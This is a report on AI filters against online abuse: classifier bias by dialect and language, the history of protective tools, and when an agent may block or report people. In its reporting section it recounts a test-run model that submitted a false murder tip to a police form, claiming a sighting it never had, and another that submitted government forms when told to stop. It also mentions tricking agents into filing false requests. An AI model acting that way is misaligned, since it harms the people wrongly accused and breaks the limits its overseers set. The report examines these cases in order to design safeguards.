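Tests on language models suggest that the problem with dialect remains. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, keeping the content the same. Of 19 models from nine organisations, 18 rated the vernacular versions as toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average, and all 19 rated them as angry more often. The set of constructed messages is small and the models date from early 2026 or before, but so many models are unlikely to err in the same direction by chance. If the gap carried over to the reporter's filter, it would wrongly hide 14% of harmless messages in the vernacular instead of 5%. Törnberg warns that checking a model against a small sample of human labels is unlikely to reveal such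 a gap.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American English. Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes from the threshold, which looks neutral but turns the higher scores into hiding more posts from people who write in African American English. Letting users set their own threshold doesn't remove this bias. A user who makes the filter stricter to escape a harassment campaign may unintentionally stop hearing from some of her Black readers.

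Filters can also fail to protect some of the people they are meant for. Wang and Song tested four models on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech filters. All four scored above 95% on the full test, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. Wang and Song then compared results on 325 hateful sentences that exist in otherwise identical versions about seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Hy4 Preview missed the versions about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. MiniMax had almost no gap. The models' explanations suggest why, as Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group.

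This matters less if the user asks the filter to hide abuse in general, since a personal attack is still abuse. All four models called insults such as "You are human garbage" hate speech, although the benchmark does not, so they may well catch most personal attacks when asked to. The result is more worrying for users who write rules about specific groups. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women did not shrink by a statistically significant amount. The definition omitted immigration status, and Hy4 then missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught. A user who lists the groups she wants protected should probably add that the list is incomplete.

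In the same tests, most of the differences in false positives between groups came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied these in 300 posts, each judged by at least five members of the community concerned. They measured how well four general-purpose models and four moderation systems agreed with those judgements, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and the systems did worst on the n-word, where the best score was 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

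Explaining reclaimed slurs in the prompt helped some of the systems and made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved a lot, but mostly because it gave lower scores to both reclaimed and hateful uses, so it would also miss more real hatred. Chance and Chang tested GPT-4o and other models from around 2024, and newer ones may understand an explanation better. But the text alone often doesn't show whether a slur is reclaimed or hateful, and they asked their human judges to suppose that the author belonged to the group. Meta similarly told PEN America that "lol you slut" means different things depending on the relationship between two people, which the company often can't infer. A personal agent often could, from its user's contacts and past conversations. It still shouldn't let through everything from people she knows, because her contacts may include abusive former partners.

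The largest gaps are between languages. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages, which native speakers wrote or checked. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a post quoting a hateful remark in order to condemn it, and how often it missed implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are the results for two recent language models built to detect harmful content:

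| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Implicit hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Implicit hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so the filters would flag far fewer harmless messages in a normal inbox. Both models protect Hindi speakers least, but they also flagged the smallest share of harmless sentences in Hindi, so comparing only false positives would wrongly suggest that they treat Hindi speakers best.

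Larger models did not fix this. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each model gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Moving from the small version of Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average in nine languages from 65% to 81%, but Arabic only rose from 55% to 59% and Hindi stayed at 54%. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety software. The study also used the models outside their intended job of judging requests to chatbots. Even the 8B version is small by current standards, so the leading models may do better in Arabic and Hindi.

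Translating messages into English before classifying them is an inexpensive partial remedy. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), this improved a language model's judgements in six of the seven languages with the least training data. Pairing translation with a conventional classifier worked even better for most of those languages. The translations came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, dated model, so a better translator might help more.

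A single user can't easily measure how well a filter handles each language or dialect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, a tester needs about 200 examples per language to have a good chance of spotting a language with an error rate of 20%, and about 800 to spot one with 15%. With only 100 examples in each of ten languages, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about 9 percentage points on average, even if the filter worked equally well in all of them. The developer of a protective agent is in a much better position to run such tests, and could publish the results for each language alongside the overall accuracy.

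## What have the tools already in use shown?

People facing online abuse have had protective tools for several years, though most predate the language models a new agent would use. We can learn more from their history about whether people adopt such tools, and what shuts them down, than about how well they protect anyone.

### Friends as the filter

In 2018 a team at MIT released Squadbox, which let people's friends screen their email. The team based the design on interviews with 18 people who had experienced harassment (Mahar, Zhang and Karger, *Squadbox*, 2018). Several already relied on friends. One forwarded messages unopened for a friend to read, and another had given a friend all her passwords.

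With Squadbox, the owner of an email account set up a filter that forwarded messages from strangers to a "squad" of friends. Messages from approved contacts skipped the squad, so the friends didn't have to read email from the owner's bank or partner. A friend approved or rejected each message, and the approved ones went to the owner's inbox. Rejected messages could stay on the Squadbox website, or arrive with a tag that the owner's email program could use to file them in a separate folder. Friends could add other tags. One interviewee wanted to hear about death threats and doxing immediately but didn't need to see insults.

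Many of the interviewees wanted to read the abuse, but at a time they chose. A columnist said knowing what her opponents thought was crucial to her job. Another woman couldn't block her abusive former partner because they had a child together, so she wanted friends to screen only his messages. Some of his emails mixed harassment with things she needed to know, and the team was working on a way for friends to cut out the abusive parts and pass on the rest. A language model could probably do much of that editing now.

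Mahar and colleagues tried Squadbox with five pairs of friends. Neither side worried much about privacy, and they worried less as time went on. Moderating was more of a problem. Engadget (2018) reported that the friends became slower to respond and less confident in their decisions, and that the owners began to feel guilty about asking. According to MIT CSAIL's *Using friends to fight online harassment*, users also worried about burdening others with the harassment. The team thought having several moderators might ease this. Five pairs are too few to show how common these problems are, and the team hoped to run a longer test with people who were being harassed. In 2025 PEN America described Squadbox as being in redevelopment and testing.

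Software would avoid most of these difficulties, since it doesn't get tired and nobody feels guilty about giving it work. Mahar and colleagues thought it nearly impossible for full automation to match human moderators, because people define harassment differently and its meaning often depends on the recipient's life. Language models have helped more with the differing definitions than with the need to know about the recipient's life.

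### Two tools that needed Twitter

Block Party, which the software engineer Tracy Chou launched in 2021, worked on Twitter (now X) and used simple rules instead of machine learning. A user could, for example, restrict mentions from strangers, and Block Party would put those mentions in a "lockout folder" for later review. Users on the higher subscription tiers could appoint helpers to check the folder and mute or block people for them.

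A rule that quarantines messages from strangers doesn't depend on their wording, so misspelled slurs and coded insults don't get around it. It also works as well in Hindi as in English, unlike the classifiers described above. But it quarantines every harmless message from a stranger and lets through abuse from people the user knows. The reporter might accept this in the week after her story, when most strangers writing to her are hostile, but the rule would also quarantine a message from the police officer who has information for her. Some platforms have similar rules. TikTok's "comment care mode" hides comments from strangers, along with comments similar to ones the user has disliked, reported or deleted. Facebook lets some users filter comments from people who have no friends or followers.

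TRFilter, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation launched in 2022, was a free tool for journalists and activists, based on Harassment Manager, open-source software from Google's Jigsaw unit. According to the Reuters Institute's *As many journalists come under attack, TRF launches a free tool*, TRFilter connected to a journalist's Twitter account and gave each comment a toxicity score. It blurred each comment's text by default, and the journalist could mute or block many accounts at once. She could also have the app save the most toxic comments to a report without reading them. The app deleted each report once she had downloaded it, and neither the foundation nor Jigsaw could see it. At launch it worked only in English.

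While designing the software, Jigsaw spoke with dozens of women journalists and activists and looked through their Twitter feeds. The researchers found it hard to tell when an episode of harassment began or ended, and any agent meant to notice an attack and tighten its filter faces the same difficulty. When TRFilter launched, a former journalism fellow told the Reuters Institute that it would be part of his newsroom training. There were no results to judge at that point, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation is the institute's core funder.

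People do seem to need the reporting function. The designers of AI Ally, an Australian dashboard for detecting and documenting abuse, surveyed 230 girls, women and gender-diverse people. They wrote in Stuff that respondents found documenting abuse especially useful when they wanted to support another target, but only a few had done so.

Block Party and TRFilter both depended on Twitter's API, and neither survived the changes to it under Elon Musk. Tracy Chou, Block Party's founder, had a deal with Twitter's previous management for free access to data. After it expired, Twitter wanted $42,000 a month, Chou told TIME. In *Tracy Chou, founder of Block Party*, an interview for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Chou said that this was the lowest of the new prices and wouldn't have covered the access Block Party needed. PEN America reports that the changes to access and pricing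 also stopped TRFilter from working as designed.

Block Party (2023) announced on 30 May that its Twitter tools would stop the next day, which left anyone in the middle of a harassment campaign one day to find another defence. Users could still log in, but the filters no longer ran and nobody could act on the messages in the lockout folders. Block Party's *What alternatives can I use to stay safe on Twitter* advised people to mute notifications from certain types of account, but said this would not collect the messages in a folder for review. It also said that most other safety tools built on Twitter had shut down. The company moved to a browser extension that helps people tighten their privacy and safety settings on several platforms.

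In its farewell message, Block Party said that it and its users had "blocked and muted millions of trolls". The company did not say how many of the blocked or muted accounts belonged to harmless strangers.

### The closure of Perspective

Even with access to X, TRFilter would soon have lost its toxicity scores, which came from Jigsaw's Perspective API. Squadbox used the same API and showed the scores to friends as an optional aid. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

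Many others relied on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw mentions various tools that Perspective inspired but doesn't recommend one. Perspective was free and responded in about a tenth of a second, so some developers who switch to one of these tools or to a language model will have to pay more or accept slower filtering.

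Developers who replace Perspective with another classifier will also have to choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. A developer could run the new classifier on some of these texts and look for the threshold that hides about as many of them as the old one did.

Even while Perspective was running, its scores could change without warning, because Jigsaw retrained the model and didn't keep the old versions available. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A user whose filter became this much more lenient might well have thought the abuse had grown worse.

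Perspective's scores were also hard to use with the threshold rule from the previous section, which needs the real probability that a message is abusive. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on data in which half the comments were toxic, and few inboxes look like that. Suppose, generously, that on such data a score equals the probability of abuse. For an inbox with a different share of abuse, the conversion is

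real odds = score / (1 − score) × abusive share / (1 − abusive share)

where odds of 0.25, or one to four, correspond to a probability of 0.2. In the reporter's ordinary week, when 3% of her messages are abusive, a score of 0.9 means a probability of only about 22%. If she wants to hide any message with at least a 20% chance of being abusive, she should set the slider to about 0.89. In the week of the attack, when 60% are abusive, the right setting is about 0.14. Her preferences haven't changed at all between the two weeks, but few people would think to move a slider that far. A replacement for Perspective could make this adjustment automatically by estimating how much of the user's recent mail was abusive.

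### Filters that platforms built

Platforms don't have to buy access to their own data, so their filters avoid the problem that ended Block Party. PEN America's 2025 survey of them includes these:

| Filter | Who can use it | What happens to a suspect message |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's Harassment Filter | Moderators of communities | It waits for a moderator to approve or remove it |
| Reddit's Modmail filter | Moderators of communities | It goes to a separate folder of the moderators' mail |
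| Twitch's AutoMod | People who stream | It stays out of the public chat until the streamer allows it |
| Instagram's hidden words | All users | It is hidden unless someone clicks to see it |
| YouTube's comment settings | People who post videos | It waits for the creator's approval |

Reddit's Modmail filter is the closest to the quarantine that PEN America proposed. It covers messages sent to moderators, who can move harmless ones back to the inbox and report abuse that it missed. The Harassment Filter, AutoMod and YouTube's settings go further and can keep a comment from being published. This prevents some global harm, because other readers never see the insult. But a mistake by one of these filters hides a harmless comment from everyone, whereas a mistaken personal quarantine hides it from only one reader.

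Users can adjust some of these filters. AutoMod catches only discrimination at its first level, but by its fourth it also catches sexual content, profanity and most forms of hostility. Reddit's moderators can list up to 15 keywords that the Harassment Filter should ignore, which could help a community whose members use a reclaimed slur. Instagram hides comments with certain offensive words by default, and users can add their own words or turn on a stricter filter. They can also temporarily limit interactions from recent followers, or from everyone except close friends. Instagram introduced these limits for influencers in 2021 and for all users in 2024.

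Twitch's Shield Mode lets a streamer prepare a set of protective settings and turn them all on at once. Twitch released it in November 2022, about a year after streamers staged a virtual walkout over "hate raids", in which crowds flood a channel with abuse. Squadbox also had an on/off switch, because harassment tends to come in waves.

The best evidence that people want such filters comes from the companies that offer them. In March 2025 Reddit told PEN America that 72% of its largest communities had adopted the Harassment Filter and 95% the Modmail filter. It also said that feedback was generally positive and that many moderators said the filters showed them material they might have missed. Twitch told PEN America that 80% of channels used AutoMod and Shield Mode, up from 20% in 2022.

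Reddit's figures cover only its largest communities, which probably receive the most abuse and so have the most reason to filter it. Twitch's growth looks less dramatic given that Shield Mode did not exist for most of 2022. Adoption can also rise because a company turned a tool on by default. Still, moderators of large communities would probably complain about a filter that kept losing their mail, so 95% adoption suggests that the Modmail filter is at least tolerable.

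YouTube has since added a tool that finds comments by meaning. *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators can now type a phrase such as "comments about my appearance" and get the matching comments as a group to review, answer or delete. They don't have to guess which words people used. YouTube also suggests topics, such as "negative feedback". But the tool searches only comments that have already arrived, and the creator has to start each search, so it is more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for avoiding one. YouTube's older hold-for-review settings still do more to spare the creator from abuse, although they don't let her describe what she wants held.

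Even the better filters cover only part of what a person receives online. PEN America found no major platform that gave all users a single dashboard for reviewing everything filtered from their comments, replies, tags and direct messages. A reporter whose attackers use three platforms would have to learn three sets of filters.

### Bluesky's labellers

Bluesky is the largest trial so far of letting outsiders do part of this work. In March 2024 it opened its moderation system to third-party "labellers", services that attach labels to posts or accounts. Users who subscribe to a labeller choose whether to hide posts with a given label, put a warning on them, or ignore the label. Blacksky, for example, runs a labeller whose categories include anti-Black harassment. The labeller cannot delete anything from the network. Bluesky's own moderation applies to everyone who uses its app, whichever labellers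 they subscribe to.

The number of labellers on Bluesky grew quickly. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024) counted 62 announced by the start of May 2024. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) counted 307 active by April 2025. By then, community labellers had issued 34.5 million labels, compared with 12.3 million from Bluesky's official labellers.

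But a label protects only people who subscribe to the service that issued it, and outsiders can't count them because Bluesky keeps subscriptions private. That is sensible, since a list of people who want protection from a certain kind of abuse could help abusers. The 34.5 million labels might therefore protect a great many people or hardly anyone. Just Security's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* says it is unclear how many users even know that labellers exist. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) notes that having to subscribe can limit a labeller's reach, but it studies only the official service.

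Bluesky's public blocklists give a rough idea of what subscription figures might look like. Anyone can create a blocklist, and subscribing to one blocks every account on it. Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 blocklists, but 56% had no subscribers and a quarter contained no accounts. Only 2.5% of users subscribed to any list, while 12.6% had blocked somebody individually. The 100 most popular lists, created by 79 people, accounted for 66% of subscribers.

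A small number of volunteers decide whom many others block, and they can add accounts to a list at any time without the subscribers' approval. Some users say lists have included them by mistake. Nearly a third of the accounts on the lists had never posted anything, although some of these may be spam accounts waiting to be used. The lists also serve purposes other than protection from abuse. Six of the 15 lists with the most subscribers were political, such as lists of "MAGA" accounts, and these six had 721,792 subscriptions between them, more than the other nine combined.

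Upkeep is harder to study, and the closest evidence is about custom feeds, which outsiders also build for Bluesky. According to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, the median feed had three subscribers, only 121 feeds had more than 1,000, and hobbyists kept them running with unpaid work and donations. A harassment labeller is probably harder to run than a custom feed, because someone has to read the abuse and handle complaints about wrong labels. Users who rely on one might lose it when its volunteers get tired, much as the friends in the Squadbox study slowed down.

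### Use and benefit

Sports bodies run protection services on a larger scale. FIFA has offered one to footballers since the 2022 men's World Cup, and the women's tennis tour and the International Tennis Federation began one for players in 2024. These services use software to scan public posts aimed at athletes, have people check what it flags, and report serious cases to platforms and sometimes to the police. FIFA's service can also hide abusive comments on a player's account from the player and their followers. The sports bodies and their contractors produce their own counts of abusive posts. These totals don't show whether athletes are better off, because a rise may mean that athletes received more abuse, that the service covered more accounts, or that it got better at finding abuse.

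The other figures in this section (adoption rates, labels issued and accounts blocked) also measure use. To find out whether a tool makes its users safer, or at least less miserable, researchers have to compare them with similar people who don't have it.

Asking users whether things improved after they installed a tool is a poor way to judge whether the tool worked. One YouTuber told the Squadbox team that harassment surged for a few days after each new video and then died down. People are most likely to look for protection at the peak of such a surge, so their situation would usually improve soon afterwards even if the tool did nothing.

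Hartmann and colleagues cite a controlled 2025 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, which found that removing toxic content from people's social media feeds caused them to spend less time there and see fewer advertisements. This suggests that platforms may lose money by offering effective filters. The study doesn't show whether users were better off, since they might have spent less time there because they felt less drawn into arguments or because the feed had become duller. Toxic posts in a general feed are also different from threats addressed to the reader.

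Sokoto and colleagues estimated how blocking affects the people who are blocked. They tracked Bluesky accounts for four weeks around the time each reached a given number of blocks, and adjusted for the accounts' earlier behavior. The blocked accounts tended to post more and gain followers. Their total toxicity also rose somewhat, but this was the sum of the scores of all their posts, so it could rise just because they posted more. One explanation the researchers offer is that people react defiantly when they feel censored. However, Bluesky doesn't tell people when they are blocked, and a controversial post could attract blocks and new followers at the same time. Blocking spares users from seeing an account, but these results give no reason to think that it quiets an abuser.

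A good trial of a protective filter would offer it to a random half of the people who ask for it and give it to the rest a month or two later. It would measure how much abuse each group saw, how distressed they were, and whether they kept posting. It should also count the harmless messages and real warnings they missed, since a filter could reduce distress while leaving its users less safe. Twitch and Reddit are well placed to run such a trial because they already have the messages and can turn a filter on for only some volunteers.

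## Should an agent block and report people on its own?

An agent that wrongly blocks or reports someone mostly harms the sender, who never agreed to the filter and can't adjust its threshold, whereas a filter that wrongly hides a message mostly harms the user, who misses something she might have wanted to read.

A filter that is accurate enough for hiding messages may be much too inaccurate for blocking and reporting people. In the ordinary week described earlier, the reporter's filter quarantined 151 messages, of which 97 were harmless. If each message came from a different person and the agent had also blocked every sender, it would have blocked 97 harmless people along with 54 abusive ones.

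### Which actions need the user's approval

The agent's tasks were ranked earlier by whom they affect and whether the user can undo them. That ranking is also a good guide to which actions need the user's approval.

| Action | Who mainly bears a mistake | Can the user undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute an account | The user | Yes, apart from messages she reads too late | None, if the agent keeps a list she can check |
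| Block an account | The sender | Partly, since the sender may have noticed | A rule she sets in advance, or a batch of names she approves |
| Add an account to a shared blocklist | The sender, with everyone who uses the list | Not once other people have copied it | Each time |
| Report a post to a platform | The sender, who may lose the post or the account | Only if the platform reverses its decision | Each time, except for narrow categories she has approved |
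| Report a person to the police or an employer | The sender, and whoever has to investigate | Rarely | Each time, after reading the full text |

Asking for approval has a cost too, because the user has to look at the message or at least a description of it. Let p be the probability that the action is justified, C_wrong the harm done if it isn't, and C_ask the cost of asking. If the user would catch every mistake, the agent should ask whenever

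(1 − p) × C_wrong > C_ask

In the units used earlier, wrongly hiding a harmless message does 1 unit of harm and reading an abusive one does 4. If the agent is 95% sure and asking means showing the user the abuse, it should ask only if a mistake would do more than 80 units of harm. If showing her a short summary instead does only half a unit of harm, the threshold drops to 10. A mistaken mute does far less harm than either threshold, while a false accusation to the police presumably does far more than both. The agent can therefore reasonably ask much more often if it can do so without upsetting the user.

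Leaving this calculation to the user has two problems. She may count only the harm to herself, although C_wrong should include harm to the sender, so the developer should probably require approval by default for any action that affects other people. She also won't catch every mistake, especially if the agent sends her 300 approval requests in an evening and she starts approving them without looking.

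### Blocking

The best argument for automatic blocking is that manual blocking requires people to read the abuse first. PEN America criticizes platforms for relying too much on blocking and reporting, which protect people only after they have encountered abuse, often repeatedly. One Twitter user who compared Gamergate to men's rights activism received hundreds of tweets an hour for about a week, until an automatic tool blocked the senders.

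But a block is a judgement about a person, and the agent may have only one message to go on. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, studied how people who post abuse behave the rest of the time. They ran 18 months of English-language Reddit comments through the Perspective API and called an account abusive if it had posted at least one comment that scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. This gave 929,000 accounts, about 3% of those that commented. They wrote a third of all the comments on Reddit, but only 2.9% of their comments were toxic. (The paper's rounded totals imply 2.5%.)

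The true share could be higher or lower. The researchers' strict thresholds miss a lot of abuse, but when they checked by hand, about 28% of the comments they had counted as toxic were not. The data end in mid-2021. Even so, an agent that assumed the author of one vile comment was generally abusive would usually be wrong.

The 2.9% figure is weaker evidence against blocking than it seems, because it covers everything an account posts. Someone who reports abuse cares about how the sender treats her, and a person who is pleasant in a gardening forum might send her nothing but abuse. The more relevant finding is that 95.6% of toxic replies came from an account that never sent the same person another, so blocking the sender after the first one would usually have prevented no further toxic replies.

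Blocking would usually have done little harm, since most people on Reddit reply to each other only once. It matters for the minority of senders who would have written again. Some of them are persistent abusers. Of the people who received toxic replies, 7.2% were attacked repeatedly by the same account, and for them a block is the obvious remedy. Others are regular readers or sources who lost their temper once. Blocking accounts one at a time does little for the 3.3% of recipients who faced a flood of abuse from many accounts at once.

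An account's history seems to be good evidence about its next message. When Kumar and colleagues checked comments that scored above 0.8, 72% of those from abusive accounts were really toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other accounts by definition had no comments above 0.9. Still, it suggests that after one abusive message the agent should quarantine the sender's later messages more readily, without blocking the sender yet.

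The agent could then block someone after a second abusive message. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag both of two harmless messages only 0.25% of the time. But the way some people write makes these mistakes more likely. If the filter flagged 14% of harmless messages in African American Vernacular English, as in the earlier example, it would wrongly flag both messages about 2% of the time. Waiting for a second message would make mistaken blocks rarer for everyone, but people who write in the vernacular would be almost eight times as likely as others to be wrongly blocked, up from almost three times under a one-message rule. The user should therefore see the names, with a short reason for each, before the agent blocks anyone.

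### What happened to people on shared blocklists

Twitter's shared blocklists show how blocking accounts without approving each one affects the people blocked. In *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018) interviewed subscribers to these lists and people who were on them. One list, the Good Game Auto Blocker, at first blocked anyone who followed more than two of a few prominent Gamergate supporters. According to one subscriber, this blocked KFC's corporate account, which follows back people who follow it. The developers kept a list of exceptions and let people appeal.

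Another list, the Block Bot, relied on volunteer moderators. Two moderators had to agree before it blocked an account, and any one moderator could lift the block. Subscribers complained about mistakes by the automatic list, but the researchers heard no such complaints about the Block Bot. However, at least one moderator blocked a number of people without good reason, and the team then added technical safeguards.

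The people blocked reacted with everything from amusement to disgust. Some could no longer see the pages of artists and public figures they liked. A game designer objected that a professional association meant to protect its members had promoted the automatic list as a way to block Twitter's worst harassers. A few said that being on a list had damaged their careers. People on a blocklist have a reason to call it unfair, and the study couldn't check what they had done. But the lists clearly included some people by mistake. Fortune (2015) reported that one widely shared list included Caroline Criado-Perez, a British feminist writer who had herself been the target of a long abuse campaign on Twitter.

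Mistakes also spread, because people made new blocklists by copying old ones. Jhaver and colleagues call this "blocking contagion". One person's grudge could cut someone off from many people who had never heard of the dispute. Protective agents could recreate the problem if they pooled their users' blocks. Developers may be tempted to do this because it would warn each user about abusers whom others had already met. An agent could treat another user's block as a reason to look more closely at an account, without copying the block.

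Most of the subscribers thought the mistakes were worth it. One worried much more about harassment hurting their career than about inconveniencing someone who couldn't contact them on Twitter. A Block Bot moderator said that many transgender people had told her they couldn't be online without it. These are good reasons to let people block freely, but the agent doesn't need to block without asking. It can mute every suspect account at once, which gives the user the same quiet, and ask her to approve the blocks after the attack.

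The agent should also save the messages behind each block. The Block Bot's moderators did so, and found that showing people their own tweets often persuaded them to drop an appeal. But the moderators didn't tell people they had been added to the list, to avoid provoking them, and people can't appeal a block they don't know about. A private agent could also provoke people by notifying them. It could instead let blocks expire after a few months unless the user renews them, which would correct some mistakes without anyone having to complain.

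### Reporting and the false police tip

A report goes to someone with power over the sender and makes a claim about what happened. An agent that writes the report may get the facts wrong, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The model involved was not an anti-abuse agent, and nobody had asked it to report anyone.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took improper actions on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

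Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so it did no known harm. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

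According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A list of forbidden actions will nearly always have gaps like this. It's safer to give a protective agent a list of places it may send reports and no way to send them anywhere else.

Instructions may not be enough even when they cover the case. According to Fortune, Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. So if the user is supposed to approve each report, the software around the model should hold it until she clicks a button. The agent should also attach exact copies of the messages and describe only what she can check against them. A sentence such as "this man has threatened me for weeks" would go out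 in her name, and it may be as false as the tip about the murder.

### Complaints by the million

Copyright owners have filed automated complaints for much longer than anyone else, so their error rates are the best available guide to how often an agent's reports might be wrong. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated and sent to Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the requests were questionable. About one in 25 targeted material that didn't match the work the sender wanted to protect, which would amount to more than four million requests in the whole set.

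People who filed complaints by hand were not obviously more accurate than automated systems. In a smaller sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, about 70% were questionable. More than a third were still questionable after the researchers excluded one very prolific sender. Automated systems differ mainly in how many bad complaints they can send before anyone notices.

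Few people contest a mistaken complaint. YouTube reported that its automatic matching system, Content ID, made about 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed only about 0.5% of them, but won about 60% of those disputes. So at least 2 million claims were wrong, and the true total may be far higher, since many people who could have won probably didn't bother to dispute. The developer of an agent can't take a lack of disputes as evidence that the agent's reports are accurate.

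These systems only had to recognise copies of a known work, which is easier than deciding whether a message is abusive. Automatic abuse reports would probably contain more mistakes, unless the agent reported only the clearest cases.

Checking reports before sending them can greatly reduce how many are sent. In November 2014 Twitter made the group Women, Action, and the Media an authorised reporter, which let it pass on complaints for special attention. According to *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015), the group's reviewers assessed 811 reports and passed on 161. Twitter responded with 70 suspensions, 18 warnings and one deleted account. The other 650 reports weren't necessarily false, but an agent that forwarded everything would have sent Twitter about five times as many reports as the group did.

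### What the law requires of a notice

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone notify them electronically of illegal content. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and include the sender's name and email address, except in notices about certain sexual offences against children. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete. An agent can fill in most of this, but the belief has to be the user's, and she can't honestly state it if she has neither seen the notice nor approved that category of notice.

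If a notice makes it clear, without detailed legal analysis, that content is illegal, the platform counts as knowing about it and may become liable if it doesn't act quickly. Much abuse is legal, however, and complaints about it depend on the platform's own rules.

Article 23 deals with misuse. After a warning, online platforms other than the smallest must stop processing notices, for a reasonable period, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. They have to consider how many such notices the sender filed, what share of the total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the sender intended. An agent that reported all 151 messages in the reporter's quarantine would do badly on the second test, since 64% of them were harmless. She could lose the use of the notice system shortly before someone posts her address. If a company filed notices for thousands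 of users through one account, a few careless users might get all of them suspended. (Who is liable for a wrongful report is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images, including AI-generated fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must include contact details, enough information to find the image, a statement of good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent, and a signature. That person can authorise someone else to sign, so the law allows for help, but it doesn't mention software agents.

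The Act's removal rules contain no specific penalty for false requests, whereas US copyright law lets people sue over knowing misrepresentations. The Act's rules also protect platforms from liability for removing lawful material in good faith. A platform with 48 hours to decide therefore has good reason to remove whatever someone reports, so an agent's mistaken requests are more likely to succeed. An abuser could also try to trick an agent into filing a false request, an attack discussed later.

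### The case for letting an agent report intimate images

The case for delegation is strongest for people whose intimate images are shared without their consent, because they must repeatedly find and report the images. *Protecting People Online*, published by MIDAS, the University of Michigan's institute for data and AI, describes a student it calls Maya. An intimate photo she had sent to a partner turned up in a private Discord server with hundreds of strangers. She reported it everywhere she could, but each site had its own rules and process, some took days to respond, and new copies kept appearing. She stopped going to campus events and her grades fell. Platforms eventually removed the most widely shared copies, but the images never disappeared completely.

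An agent could take over much of this work, and speed matters to the people affected. Sarita Schoenebeck and colleagues surveyed nearly 4,000 people in 14 regions and found that women strongly favoured removing content quickly and permanently banning repeat offenders. The women considered temporary suspensions and financial compensation much less effective.

In 2025 MIDAS gave Schoenebeck, Qiwei Li and Eric Gilbert a pilot grant to build web-based agents that locate, report and monitor such images for victims. MIDAS gives no results for the project, such as how many copies the agents found or how often they reported the wrong image. Trials would need to measure both, and also how much distressing material users still had to look at. Such agents can't search everywhere, and a private server like the one where Maya's photo first spread would be hard to reach.

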